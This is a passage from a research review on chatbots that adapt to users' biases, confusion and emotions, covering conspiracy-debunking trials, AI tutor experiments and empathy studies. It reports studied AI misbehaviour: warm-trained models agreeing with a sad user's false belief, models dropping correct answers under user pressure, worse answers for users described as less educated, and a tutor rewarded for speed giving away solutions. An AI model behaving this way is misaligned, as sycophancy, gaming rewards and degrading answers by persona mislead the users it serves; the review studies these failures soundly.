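When instructed to act biased, the model also showed bias in five of the six combinations of problem and dialogue where people showed no significant bias. With the two milder instructions, it matched people on whether there was significant bias in nine of all 12 combinations. GPT-5, a newer model, matched them in only four with the most basic instruction, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better stand-in for a biased person.

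### Does a biased user make the model biased?

A system that corrects users' reasoning must also reason well after reading what they wrote. *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts* (2025) warns of a vicious cycle in which a biased question produces a skewed answer that strengthens the user's bias.

In August 2026, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs tested part of this cycle in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. They gave eight models decision problems in a neutral version and a version designed to induce one of nine biases, and scored how much the answers differed. A score of 0 means no difference, and the averages ignore the direction of any difference. The models answered with no earlier user message, after a neutral one, and after one that expressed a bias. The neutral message let the researchers separate the effect of a biased message from the effect of having any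 earlier conversation.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the average score was 0.350 with no message, 0.436 after a neutral message and 0.401 after a biased one. The conversation itself made the model more sensitive to how a problem was presented, but the biased content reduced this effect. Seven of the eight models had higher scores after a neutral message than with no message. Compared with no message, a biased message raised the scores of six models by between 0.022 and 0.051, left GPT-4o's unchanged and lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's by 0.064.

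When a user showed a particular bias, such as following the crowd, models did not become especially likely to show the same one. The researchers suggest that models learned in training to resist openly biased statements, but they did not test this explanation. The clearest exception to this resistance was the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, which increased in all eight models. A student who expects to finish a dissertation in two weeks may therefore get an overoptimistic schedule instead of a correction.

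These results imply that designers of a model meant to correct users need to test it in conversation as well as on isolated questions. They could also have it reconsider a decision in a fresh context, with neutral wording and only the relevant facts. The size of the problem in current systems is uncertain, because the eight models were several generations old by August 2026. The study is also limited because language models wrote and checked the users' messages, and each test covered only one exchange. It doesn't measure sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, because the models made their own decisions and did not have to comment on the user's.

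Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, proposes a simpler check, adapted from research on human decisions. After a model has answered, the user asks, "Could you be wrong?" In one demonstration, ChatGPT described how too many options make people choose badly or not at all. It didn't mention that this effect is disputed until it was asked the follow-up question. A review of 50 experiments had found that the effect was close to zero on average. A chatbot that skipped this check might warn users about a bias they probably don't have. Hills gives examples but no error rates, and the question can raise doubts about correct answers as well as wrong ones.

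### Correcting false beliefs

The best evidence that chatbots can correct users concerns false beliefs, which are easier to check than biased reasoning. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons. Someone who doubts the Moon landings because the flag seemed to wave needs to hear about the rod that held it out, not a general lecture on conspiracy theories. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

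Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the journal *Science* attached an expression of concern to the study in 2026. According to a notice by Phelan for the journal's publisher, the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added spurious rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses. These data still show a reduction in belief of about 20 per cent.

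Two experiments with 2,193 people in total, reported in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), support the finding and help explain it. In the first, the researchers changed one feature of the dialogue at a time. The standard version lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. The reduction was 11.6 points when the model was told to inform rather than persuade, 13.8 when its replies were about half as long, and 11.9 when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate. None of these reductions differed reliably from the standard one, although the experiment could have missed differences smaller than about six points.

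Barring the model from using evidence or reasoned argument was the only change that clearly weakened the effect, and belief then fell by just 3.8 points. The model turned to stories, analogies and appeals to feeling instead, and 91 per cent of its first messages asked the user to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. Across the conversations, greater use of evidence was associated with larger changes in belief, but greater rapport was not.

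The second experiment included a control group that discussed an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard dialogue and by 1.4 in the control group. A single tailored message lowered it by 11.8 points, so most of the effect did not require a conversation. Among people who had leaned towards believing the theory, 23 per cent leaned against it after the standard dialogue. Most of the others still leaned towards it, though less confidently.

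Other trials have extended the method. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found similar reductions when people thought they were talking to a human expert. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues) reported that tailored conversations reduced false beliefs about stolen elections. Members of the original team worked on both studies, so independent replications would be valuable.

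In the conspiracy experiments, participants stated their belief and their reasons, and the model responded with counterevidence, so it did not have to detect a bias. Evidence is much less useful against framing effects, because a person who prefers plan A in the tunnel problem already has all the relevant facts. Success with conspiracy theories therefore doesn't show that a chatbot could correct framing effects or status quo bias. Showing this would require a trial in which people made real choices after a debiasing conversation, with a control group and a measure of whether their choices became more consistent.

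### Is it paternalistic to correct a user?

Paternalism means interfering with somebody's choice for their own good. A chatbot that treats a user's decision as a symptom of bias risks doing this, especially if the user only asked for information. The user may have reasons they did not mention. The system's standard of rationality may also reflect its designers' preferences, for example if they regard caution with money as rational and a wish to spend it while healthy as a mistake.

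One response is that a chatbot cannot avoid influencing the user. Pilli and Nallur point out that even a random presentation of options affects what people choose. A chatbot that lists the monthly pension first, or describes the lump sum as "money now", influences the decision. This is a reason to present the options as evenly as possible, and it doesn't entitle the system to steer the user towards whichever one it rates higher.

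A better defence of correction is that the chatbot can show its reasoning and leave the decision to the user. Correction still seems to work when people know about it, so there is little excuse for doing it covertly. In one version of the conspiracy experiment, the researchers told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and belief still fell by 9.1 points. That fall was not reliably different from the one in the standard version, although disclosure may have moderately weakened the effect.

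Showing the reasoning protects users only if the claims in it are accurate. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. People rated the model that argued for a theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it. Instructing the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theories. So a user's satisfaction with an explanation is weak evidence that it improved their reasoning.

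When a user's choice may depend on how an option is framed, a chatbot can show both descriptions without claiming to have found a bias. It can say that plan A will save 25 people and that 75 will die, then ask whether the choice still seems right. The user can check that the descriptions are equivalent, and someone who dislikes gambles can keep their answer without having to defend it. This works well when the two descriptions are short. It is harder with a pension that has many conditions, because each comparison gives the user more to take in. A saver who has already lost track of a dozen figures may be unable to judge another argument, however openly the chatbot presents it.

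## Does adjusting detail and style to the user improve understanding?

A system can correctly judge that a user is confused or overloaded and still write a reply that doesn't help. It may shorten an explanation by cutting a step the user needed, or change only the tone. To find out whether adapting helps, researchers have to compare adapted replies with unadapted ones and test what people understood or decided, but few studies have done both.

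### How a system can adapt

The easiest method is to put instructions in the prompt, the text that a language model receives along with the user's message. For example, a developer can tell the model to define technical terms or to ask what a student was thinking before correcting a mistake. Better instructions produce replies that score higher on the usual ratings. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o guidance on responding to children's maths mistakes. One version came from interviews with expert tutors. A language model wrote another from examples of how experts and novices had responded to such mistakes, and this version led to higher-rated replies. Experts apparently can't put everything they do into words. But GPT-4o also supplied the ratings, which the researchers checked against those of human tutors,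 and no child received the replies.

Instructions can also become less effective in long conversations. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a review of 88 studies, cites work on LLM Spanish tutors that were told to keep to a learner's level but drifted away from it.

Another method is stored memory. The system keeps notes about the user and adds them to the prompt in later conversations, so a person who has explained their pension once does not have to explain it again. The notes help only if the model draws the right conclusions from them.

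Developers can also train a model on feedback, rewarding replies that people or other models rate highly. The model then learns to produce whatever the reward measures. Adak and colleagues describe an experiment in which rewarding a tutor for getting simulated students to solve problems quickly led it to give away more solutions. A reward based on what students remember a month later would be closer to the goal, but developers would have to wait for it and then work out which of perhaps fifty messages had helped.

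With any of these methods, the system can still act on a single guess about the user. Explicit planning accounts for how uncertain the guess is.

### Planning with an uncertain estimate

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard engineering framework for choosing actions when the true state of a situation is hidden. It specifies the possible states, the available actions, how each action may change the state, how likely each observation is in each state, and how good each outcome would be. The system keeps a probability for each possible state, updates these probabilities after every observation, and picks the action with the best expected outcome.

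Take the pension saver again, and suppose that 20 per cent of users are confused at this point in a conversation. Half of confused users repeat a question, compared with 10 per cent of the others. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

If 20 of 100 users are confused, and 10 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80 repeat a question, then 10 of the 18 users who repeat a question are confused. A repeated question therefore raises the probability that a user is confused from 0.20 to about 0.56. Knowledge tracing does the same calculation after each answer.

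The system can now simplify its reply, leave it unchanged, or ask the user what is unclear. Suppose simplifying scores +1 if the user is confused and −1 if not, and leaving the reply unchanged scores the reverse. If the user is confused with probability *p*, the expected scores are 2*p* − 1 for simplifying and 1 − 2*p* for leaving the reply unchanged. Asking scores 0.3 in both cases, because it usually leads to the right reply but takes the user's time.

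| What the system has observed | Probability of confusion | Simplify | Leave unchanged | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 | −0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| A new message with no repeated question | 0.12 | −0.76 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| One repeated question | 0.56 | 0.11 | −0.11 | 0.30 |
| Two repeated questions | 0.86 | 0.72 | −0.72 | 0.30 |

Asking is the best option when the other two both score below 0.3, which happens when the probability of confusion is between 0.35 and 0.65. After one repeated question, the system should therefore ask, even though the user is more likely than not to be confused. After two, it should simplify without asking if the second repetition is as informative as the first. The second is probably less informative, since a user who repeats a question because the chatbot ignored half of it will probably repeat it again for the same reason.

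The best action also depends on the stakes. If questions irritate users enough to lower the score for asking to 0.1, asking is worthwhile only when the probability of confusion, *p*, is between 0.45 and 0.55, and the system should simplify after a single repetition. If leaving a confused saver alone instead scores −3, because the pension choice is irreversible, leaving the reply unchanged has an expected score of 1 − 4*p*. Asking is then better when *p* is above 0.175, so the system should ask before it has seen any sign of confusion. A full POMDP would also look several turns ahead and calculate the value of asking from what the system could do with the answer.

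*Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, April 2026) applied this framework to language models. Its system, COMPASS, explains plans for teams of robots and people on building sites and farms. COMPASS can't observe the user's attention and understanding directly, so it estimates the probability of each level, such as low, medium or high. It uses these probabilities to choose the explanation's length (short or long), tone (formal or casual) and format (paragraph, numbered list or bullet points). It then inserts these choices into a prompt template, and a language model writes the explanation.

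COMPASS values each option by how often users with the same profile, such as robotics experts, have accepted explanations that used it. It estimates the acceptance rate as *r* = (accepted + 1) / (accepted + rejected + 2) and then calculates:

value = 5 + 15*κr*^0.88

Here *κ* is 1 if the option suits the user's hidden state, 0.75 if it partly does and 0.5 if it doesn't. In a demonstration, experts' verdicts on paragraphs went from 29 acceptances and 8 rejections to 34 acceptances and 57 rejections. This lowered *r* from 0.77 to 0.38 and the value of a well-suited paragraph from about 17 to about 11. COMPASS then switched to a step-by-step list. When the expert's predicted attention fell at the end of a long day, COMPASS switched to a short explanation in bullet points.

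The demonstration shows that the planning works, but COMPASS needs a separate program to predict users' attention and understanding. That program is the hardest part, and Vázquez and colleagues assumed it rather than building it. COMPASS aims for users to accept its explanations, but a user may accept a pleasant explanation that they have misunderstood. It also cannot ask users about their state. The researchers made feedback optional because stating preferences takes effort. That is a fair concern, but the worked example suggests that a planner that cannot ask questions will sometimes have only poor options.

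In one test, 32 people rated an explanation, chose the detail, tone and format they preferred, and then rated a second version adapted to those choices. The test relied on stated preferences, not inferred cognitive states. Across two tasks, 85 of the 192 ratings rose, 54 stayed the same and 53 fell. People evidently don't always prefer an explanation in the style they asked for.

### Asking without adding to the load

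A question helps only if the user can answer it easily. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) cites research in which language models asked generic questions that missed the real source of trouble, and these questions became more frequent as the conversation went on. People usually stop trying to clarify after one or two attempts.

The order of questions also matters. In *Prism*, Liao, Liao and Zhao (2026) trained a model to work out which questions depend on the answers to others. When someone is planning a trip, the model settles the destination before suggesting activities, so the user doesn't have to consider diving in a place that turns out to be too cold. It groups independent questions in one table. Compared with an earlier system that asked its questions one by one, Prism cut the time people needed by 34.8 per cent and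 raised their ratings of the interaction by 14.4 per cent. Both systems asked questions, so the result doesn't show whether asking is better than making a good guess.

### Do language models respond to what a learner does?

Older tutoring programs change their help whenever a student makes a particular mistake, because their designers wrote rules for it. In *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, Borchers and Shou (2025) tested whether language models do the same without such rules. They gave three models 75 situations from a program that teaches equation solving, including information such as the student's correct steps, errors and hints. They then removed one kind of information at a time. If a model had been adapting to the student's errors, its advice should have changed when they removed the errors from the prompt.

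Only one of the 15 comparisons was statistically significant. Llama3-70B's advice changed when the researchers removed the student's errors, but that could be chance, since 15 independent tests would produce at least one false positive more than half the time. The test was strict, though. It compared pairs of replies to the same problem with pairs drawn at random from all the problems, so removing a detail had to change the advice about as much as switching to a different equation would. The models may have adapted in smaller ways that the test missed. They also date from 2024.

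*Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) found similar evidence by comparing a human teacher's comments on successive student drafts with those of six language models. The teacher significantly changed the frequency of five types of comment between drafts. The best model did so for three types, and some models did so for none.

One reason for weak adaptation may be that models misjudge learners. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, had GPT-4.1 predict whether students would get the next step of a chemistry problem right, based on what they had just said. Students succeeded on about 36 per cent of steps, but the model's predictions averaged 69 per cent, rising to 83 per cent when it also received the problem and the student's earlier work. The model was also only slightly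 better than chance at telling correct steps from incorrect ones. When one of each was compared, it gave the correct step the higher probability 53 per cent of the time without the extra context and 57 per cent with it, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The data came from only ten students, and GPT-4.1 is no longer a leading model. But giving the model more information about the learner made its overestimate worse, so stored memory could lead an AI tutor to overrate its students and withdraw help too early.

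### Trials of AI tutors

Most of the evidence on learning comes from education, where researchers can test students with exams. Adak and colleagues found that 77 of the 88 studies they reviewed assessed the quality of the teaching, but only 10 measured whether people learned. Only one met their strict standard for testing whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. Only 20 studies included an explicit estimate of the learner's state, and 14 of those used it to choose the tutor's next action.

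As with adaptive automation, a trial can isolate the effect of adapting only if the comparison group gets the same help without the adaptation.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in ten high schools in Taipei. All the students took a five-month Python course with the same chatbot, which held back answers until they had made an effort. The researchers randomly assigned each student either to a fixed sequence of practice problems, from easy to hard, or to problems chosen for that student.

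A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) chose each student's next problem. Its hidden state consisted of the student's starting level, the highest level they could reach and how fast they learned. Whether an answer was right or wrong was poor evidence of this state, because beginners nearly always fail at first over a missing bracket or a similar mistake. A language model therefore estimated how many serious attempts the student had made and whether they had used the chatbot to understand the problem or just to get the answer. The program kept a large set of possible states, weighted by how well each fitted this evidence. It then simulated many sequences of problems and gave the student the first problem of the best sequence.

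Among the 770 students analyzed, those given the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI, enough to move an average student to about the 56th percentile. The standard error implies a range of roughly 0.02 to 0.28, so the true effect could be very small. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Students with the adaptive sequence solved about as many problems as the others, but spent more time on them and had more productive conversations with the chatbot. Chung and colleagues think this engagement produced the gain, although they did not randomly assign engagement.

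This trial is the best evidence that adapting to an inferred state can improve learning. However, the system adapted the difficulty of the next problem, so the trial didn't test whether changing the wording or detail of an explanation would help.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) compared prewritten hints with tutoring by chat. In five British secondary schools, 165 students who got a maths question wrong received either a hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a human or LearnLM, a language model adapted for teaching. A human tutor checked every message LearnLM wrote. Students then answered the same question correctly 65.4 per cent of the time after a hint, 91.2 per cent after a chat with a human and 93.0 per cent after a chat with LearnLM.

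On the first question of the next topic, the figures were 56.2, 60.7 and 66.2 per cent. LearnLM's 5.5-point advantage over the human tutors has a 95 per cent credible interval from −1.4 to 12.4, so it may not be real. LearnLM also did not have to work out what the student had misunderstood, because its prompt contained the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it.

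The human supervisors approved 76.4 per cent of LearnLM's messages with at most a trivial change, but 44.3 per cent of their edits concerned pacing, usually because a student was losing patience. LearnLM tended to keep probing after the student had understood. One tutor described children who had the answer and just wanted to leave. The model could explain the maths, but it still relied heavily on people to judge when to stop.

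Without that supervision, students may ignore the tutor. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, for two years in 18 schools in Tennessee. Access to Khan Academy and Khanmigo raised maths scores by 1.3 national percentile ranks per term, about the same as practice on Khan Academy without AI. Nearly all the students tried Khanmigo, but the typical student messaged it in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Many messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts, which give a system very little information about a student's state of mind.

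Other trials have found larger benefits. Adak and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Kestin and colleagues in which students learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than from active learning in class. Adak and colleagues also cite a conversational tutor that students found more engaging than reading, though it gave them no significant advantage on a test soon afterwards. They conclude that AI tutors can teach, but that results depend on the tutor's design, the students' engagement and when researchers measure learning.

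### Better ratings, worse decisions

Outside education, studies often measure only satisfaction. *Emotion-Adaptive Large Language Model–Driven Clinical Decision Support* (Zhang, Bae and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that explains predictions about patients' cannabis intoxication. The system estimated the user's emotional state from a webcam and the words they typed. When it detected stress or uncertainty, it gave more detailed, step-by-step explanations in a supportive tone, and otherwise it was brief.

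Thirty-three people used an adaptive system that detects emotions and a version without emotion detection. They rated the clarity of the adaptive system's explanations at 8.09 out of 10, compared with 6.39 for the other version, and its trustworthiness at 7.85, compared with 5.91. Their stress fell by about the same amount with both. Only four of the participants were clinicians, and the study did not measure whether anyone made better decisions. The adaptive version also used a second language model trained on counselling conversations, which could explain its higher ratings even if the emotion detection had no effect. Participants were also happier with its response time, which suggests that a good overall impression raised all its scores.

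Some explanations became so supportive that they neglected the clinical question. The rule is also doubtful, because extra steps suit a confused user but not an overloaded one, and the system's emotional categories don't distinguish between them.

Experiments on AI errors show that people's ratings of explanations are not a reliable measure of understanding. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), when the AI was wrong, the odds that people accepted its answer were 1.7 times as high with the style of explanation they rated most helpful as with another style they rated lower. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised people's accuracy on law school admission test questions to 72.5 per cent, from 48.5 per cent when they received only the AI's answer. However, people still failed to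 correct more than half of the AI's errors with these explanations, which they rated highest for trust.

The length of an explanation may also affect whether people catch errors. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, showed 24 people GPT-5's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions. The researchers had altered seven of the answers, reversing the conclusion or putting some other error in it, but left the reasoning intact. People recognised an incorrect answer an estimated 54 per cent of the time when the explanation was medium-length, 25 per cent when short and 31 per cent when long. Length made little difference when the answer was correct.

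A short explanation may offer too little to check, and a long one may tire the reader or look authoritative. But each question came with only one explanation, so the seven incorrect answers were spread over three lengths, and the medium explanations may have contained the most obvious errors. The estimates are also imprecise, ranging from 36 to 71 per cent for medium explanations and from 17 to 49 per cent for long ones. The longest explanation had only 150 words, which many chatbots exceed in an ordinary reply. The result justifies testing explanations of different lengths for the same question, but not aiming for a particular word count. It also concerns a different outcome from the study of 84,000 conversations, in which longer replies went with fewer repeated questions, since a reply can be wrong even when the reader has nothing more to ask.

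### Repair over several turns

If the first reply fails, the user can object or ask again. Lachenmaier and colleagues tested how five models responded to such follow-ups, using 5,111 maths problems, about half of which had no answer because information was missing. After each reply they asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the specific answer was correct, or suggested that it should be 36, which was never the right answer.

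The models answered 85 to 98 per cent of the solvable problems correctly. When a problem was unsolvable, they recognised this and declined to give a number only 18 to 45 per cent of the time. They often mentioned that something was missing and then answered anyway, whereas a person would normally ask for it.

The models had opposite weaknesses when asked follow-up questions. GPT-4o kept more than 99 per cent of its correct answers to solvable problems, but it also kept 72 to 77 per cent of its incorrect answers to solvable and unsolvable problems. A version of DeepSeek-R1 corrected 62 to 70 per cent of its errors on solvable problems, but abandoned 31 to 43 per cent of its correct answers. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, rarely changed its answer when asked whether it was sure. But when the user suggested 36, it gave wrong answers to 22.6 per cent of the unsolvable problems it had previously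 handled correctly.

A user can't tell from one exchange whether they have a model that keeps its answer despite a justified objection or one that may change a right answer to a wrong one when they express doubt. This also limits the usefulness of Hills's suggestion to ask a model "Could you be wrong?"

The experiment tested how models respond to doubts about an answer, not to trouble understanding it. A user may ask "Are you sure?" after finding a mistake or because they didn't follow the explanation. A good response would check the answer again and, if it is correct, explain it differently. Lachenmaier and colleagues did not measure how well the models rephrased their explanations, and no human users took part, so the study doesn't show whether repair improves understanding.

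### When adaptation does harm

When a system adapts to what it infers about a user, its answers can get worse. In 2024, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara placed short biographies of invented users before factual questions. Three leading models of the time made more errors, gave more untruthful answers and refused more often when the biography described someone with less education, weaker English or an origin outside the United States. Some of these users might have benefited from a simpler explanation, but that doesn't justify a wrong answer, because the correct answer to a factual question is the same whoever asks.

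Chen and colleagues' steering experiment points to the same danger, since a model replied that there were no direct flights when it treated the user as poor. Developers can check for this by sending a model the same question with different user descriptions and marking every reply against the same list of essential facts. A reply for a beginner may define more terms and leave out finer points, but it should keep the facts the user needs to make a decision.

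Such tests become more necessary as systems store more about their users, because a note that somebody has "limited education" can affect every later reply. A system can avoid much of this risk by asking whether someone wants a short or a detailed explanation instead of guessing their education.

Help can also do harm by removing effort that people would have learned from, as the experiments on useful confusion suggest. Friedman and colleagues cite a study in which people took notes with different amounts of AI assistance. Participants preferred the most assistance because it was easiest, but scored better on a test after a moderate amount. A system trained on their preferences would have drifted towards giving the most assistance, even though they learned less with it. The LearnLM team cites evidence that AI tutors without suitable safeguards can harm learning.

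Withholding answers can also drive students away. According to a press summary listed by EdWorkingPapers, the site that published the Tennessee study, students largely stopped using Khanmigo when it wouldn't give them answers. Adjusting the difficulty of the problems may help. In Chung and colleagues' trial, the chatbot withheld answers from everyone, but students used it more productively when the problems were at the right level. Some of the impatience tutors see may therefore come from the task, and rewording the explanation won't fix that.

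## How does modelling a user's state differ from simulating emotion?

A chatbot may change its wording because it has inferred what the user misunderstood, or only to sound caring. Suppose the pension saver asks, "It says the monthly pension is for life, but what happens when my pot runs out?"

A warm reply might read, "I'm so sorry, this sounds really stressful, and lots of people feel lost at this point. The good news is that the monthly pension is guaranteed for life, so be kind to yourself and take your time." Most readers would probably call this empathic, but it repeats the phrase that confused the saver.

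A plain reply might be: "The payments don't stop when your pot is used up. You hand the pot to the provider, which then pays you for as long as you live. Money from people who die early helps to pay those who live longer." This offers no sympathy, but it corrects the saver's belief that they will be living off their own pot. To write it, a system has to infer that belief from the question, whereas the warm reply only requires noticing that somebody is struggling.

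### Are chatbots more empathic than doctors?

Most studies of chatbot empathy measure how caring a reply sounds. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies that compared chatbots' answers to patients with those of doctors, nurses and other staff. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot received significantly higher empathy ratings than the staff. Both exceptions concerned dermatology.

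The researchers could pool data from thirteen studies, including one of the exceptions. Chatbots scored 0.87 standard deviations higher than humans (95 per cent confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20), or roughly two points on a ten-point scale. If ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen chatbot reply has a 73 per cent chance of being rated above a randomly chosen human one (Φ(0.87/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution).

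The raters only read text, so tone of voice and body language could not help the human staff. The raters were clinicians, students, lay people or other patients, never the patients who had asked the questions, and such groups can disagree. In a study of questions about lupus, only the specialists rated GPT-4 significantly above the human doctors when reading the Chinese versions, while only the patients did so when reading the English versions.

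Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures, often a single question about "empathy or bedside manner". The only study with a validated questionnaire found a chatbot advantage of 0.15 standard deviations, the smallest among the pooled studies that favoured the chatbot, but it covered just four patient emails. Reply length probably contributed to some of the larger differences. In a study of breast reconstruction, ChatGPT's full replies scored significantly higher than clinicians' replies, but its brief ones did not.

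The human replies were often a weak comparison too. One of the largest gaps came from a study of doctors who answered strangers' questions on Reddit for free. Raters judged 45.1 per cent of the chatbot's replies to be empathic and 4.6 per cent of the doctors'. Only two studies used clinicians who were writing to their own patients and could see the patients' records. One favoured the chatbot and the other favoured the clinicians. The ratings are good evidence that chatbots write kinder messages than busy professionals do, but the raters did not check whether patients understood the messages.

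The psychologist Mark Thornton explains the high ratings without appealing to any insight into the individual. Speaking to the Association for Psychological Science, he compared a language model's reply to the average of many people's guesses at a cow's weight, which is usually better than any one guess. A model trained on countless examples of people comforting one another can similarly leave out the clumsy parts of each. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, a 2026 paper, describes such replies as popular but formulaic. Writing a message that would comfort almost anybody requires very little information about the recipient.

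### How do users rate their own conversations?

*SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings from the users themselves. Over about four weeks, 109 employees of a large technology company had 695 conversations with one of four chatbots about writing tasks, new skills, and personal or work problems. The conversations averaged ten turns, while most of the studies in the medical review used single replies. After each conversation, the users reviewed every reply and rated seven aspects of empathy, such as whether the chatbot had understood their feelings, grasped their point of view and remembered what they had told it.

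When a user rated any reply as poor, their empathy rating for the whole conversation was 0.66 points lower on a five-point scale, after adjustment for the chatbot, the topic and the user's characteristics. The poor reply may not have caused all of this difference, because the same person gave both ratings and a generally dissatisfied user would mark down both.

Ratings of the seven aspects also tended to rise and fall together. Their internal consistency, measured by Cronbach's alpha, was 0.94 out of 1, which implies an average correlation of about 0.69 between the seven questions if they have equal variance. Overall empathy ratings also correlated at 0.62 with whether users felt they had completed their task. Users who got what they wanted apparently rated the chatbot highly on every aspect, so we can't tell from a high empathy score whether it understood them or merely sounded kind. Users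 did sometimes distinguish between the aspects, though. They rated 8.4 per cent of the replies they scored on all seven as good on one aspect and poor on another.

The difference is clearer in individual cases than in the averages. One participant was worried about making progress on several projects, and the chatbot listed seven suggestions, which the participant called "kind of overwhelming". The chatbot apologised and offered three simpler suggestions, but the participant rated these as poor because the empathy was "superficial". The chatbot did not have to infer the overload, since the participant had reported it, but it did not ask what was making the projects hard to manage. Another participant, who had to give feedback four times to get a detailed training plan for a week-long hike, complained about the lack of follow-up questions, not a lack of warmth.

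People's feelings about a conversation are also hard to judge from the transcript. Suh and colleagues had GPT-4o read 672 of the conversations and predict users' empathy ratings on a five-level scale. It was right 48.7 per cent of the time, compared with 46.7 per cent for always predicting "very good", the top rating, which users gave to 314 of the conversations. The model did a little better at ranking the conversations, with a correlation of 0.37. These results are a reason for caution about the medical studies, whose raters also had only the text.

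### Does it matter who people think wrote the reply?

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional experience of their own and received a reply written by a language model. The researchers told some participants that a person had written it and others that an AI had. People who believed that the reply came from a person found it more empathic and supportive, and it left them with more positive and fewer negative feelings. The effect held across different models, reply lengths and delays. Participants also valued replies labelled as human less when they suspected that the writer had used AI.

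*It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a study in which researchers prompted a model to emphasise understanding, shared feeling or concern. Replies that emphasised understanding received almost the same ratings whether they were labelled as human or AI, but the human label made a clear difference when replies expressed shared feeling or concern. People seem willing to accept that a machine has understood them, but not that it feels for them.

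Festor and colleagues found much less evidence that an AI label lowers empathy ratings. In their first experiment, 641 people read relationship advice with a human label, an AI label or no label. On a five-point scale of cognitive empathy, GPT-4's advice scored 4.18 with the human label and 3.98 with the AI label, but the overall effect of the label was not statistically significant. These participants were judging advice to somebody else, whereas Rubin and colleagues' participants had just described their own troubles. Sincerity probably matters more to the person in trouble. The researchers had also selected the AI texts that earlier readers found most human, which may have reduced the label's effect.

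An AI's better wording can offset the penalty for being labelled as AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) cites an experiment in which people felt equally heard by accurately labelled AI and human replies. Even so, many people prefer a human when they have the choice, as Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht report in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026). In Rubin and colleagues' research, some participants chose to wait for a person to read their story, even if that person wouldn't reply. According to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025), people were willing to wait days or weeks for a human response.

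### Does training a model to be warm make it less accurate?

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether developers can add caring language without affecting a model's answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, with more empathy, informality and validation, and told it to preserve the exact meaning and facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared them with the original versions of those models on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories.

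The warm models made more errors on all four sets of questions, with increases from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase on plain questions was 7.43. That is still large, because the original models' error rates were only 4 to 35 per cent.

The researchers also added to each question a sentence about the user's feelings, relationship with the chatbot or stakes. Some versions included a mistaken belief about the answer as well. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

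| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An emotion (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness widened the gap more than any other personal detail, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. In the paper's example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model sympathises and agrees.

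Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- Training might have damaged the models' general abilities. But on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except for the smallest model on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- Warm replies were shorter, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. After adjustment for length, warmth still added 6.99 points.
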